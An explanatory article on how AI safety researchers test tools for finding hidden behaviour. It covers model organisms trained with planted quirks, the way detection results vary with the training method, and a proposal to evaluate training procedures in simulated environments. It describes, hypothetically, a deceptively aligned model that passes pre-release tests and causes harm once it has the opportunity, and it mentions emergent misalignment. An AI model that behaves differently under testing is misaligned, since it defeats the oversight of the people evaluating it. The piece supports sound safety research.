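Researchers who develop tools for finding hidden behaviour often test them on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave in some unwanted or unusual way. Because the researchers know which behaviour they planted, they can check whether a tool finds it. But a tool might succeed only because of how they planted it.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two open models with about a billion parameters. Each had one of three harmless quirks: accepting false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts.

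Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods. Some fine-tuned a finished model on examples of the quirk, and others used documents that mentioned it. The most realistic method included the quirk in the data for one of the model's original training stages. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points of a reference model. Otherwise, a tool could do better on one model simply because that model's quirk was stronger.

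The tools' success still varied widely. One of them, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It helped identify the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in those made with the most realistic method. The researchers also trained another 96 models to imitate the answers of models with quirks. For those that learned from a trained model organism, the average was 16.3%. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model.

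The study mainly varies the training method, despite the word "lottery" in its title. Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of chance separately by training the cake models with three data orders, and the tools' scores barely changed. This suggests that the differences between methods are not just seed noise. However, the tools did poorly on the cake quirk, which left little room for scores to vary, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test on the other quirks. The runs also started from the same pretrained model.

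Results from these tools seem to carry over to another seed more easily than to another training method. If a tool finds hidden behaviour in one model organism, even with every seed, a company still learns little about whether the tool would find it in the company's own model.

### Testing the model or the procedure

A developer can respond to variation between runs by testing the exact model it plans to release. If a harmful behaviour appears in one run out of 512, the developer can find out whether this model has it without knowing that rate, as long as the test would reveal the behaviour. The preference for a white gem over a yellow line was easy to measure, but only because someone thought to offer that choice.

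In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025), a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes testing the training procedure instead. He treats the procedure as a program that takes in data and produces a model. The tester would run this program in many simulated environments, each with its own artificial training data and simulated people, then continue each simulation to see what the resulting model does. The tester would also decide what counts as failure, which could range from unfair decisions to an AI taking control.

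If the environments are drawn at random from a wider collection, the results support a statistical guarantee about new environments drawn the same way. For example, no failures in 300 environments would suggest, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about 1%.

| What the developer tests | Question that the test answers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model it will release | Does this model fail on these inputs? | Other inputs, and any retrained model |
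| Several runs with new seeds | How much does the result depend on chance? | Other training data, and failures that the test cannot reveal |
| The procedure in many simulated environments | How often does the procedure produce a model that fails? | Whether the real world resembles the simulations, and whether the released model is one of the failures |

Kalai's proposal is most useful for failures that are too dangerous to wait for. A deceptively aligned model might pass every test before release and cause harm only once it had the opportunity. In a simulation, the tester can give it that opportunity. A model trained entirely on a simulated world might also have fewer clues to tell a test from real use, although a capable model might still notice that its world was artificial.

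Kalai acknowledges that the guarantee requires the real world to be a plausible draw from the same collection of simulated environments, and that those environments could be too simple or define failure too strictly. A varied collection is still safer than a single detailed simulation, which gives no guarantee if it is wrong. The collection doesn't have to match reality in every detail, but it has to include the conditions that would make the procedure fail.

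Cost is the other obstacle, because every environment needs its own training run. Small models could make the test affordable, but they may not fail in the same ways as large ones. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment with insecure code, no model with fewer than 30 billion parameters showed emergent misalignment, so testing that procedure only on small models would have missed it.
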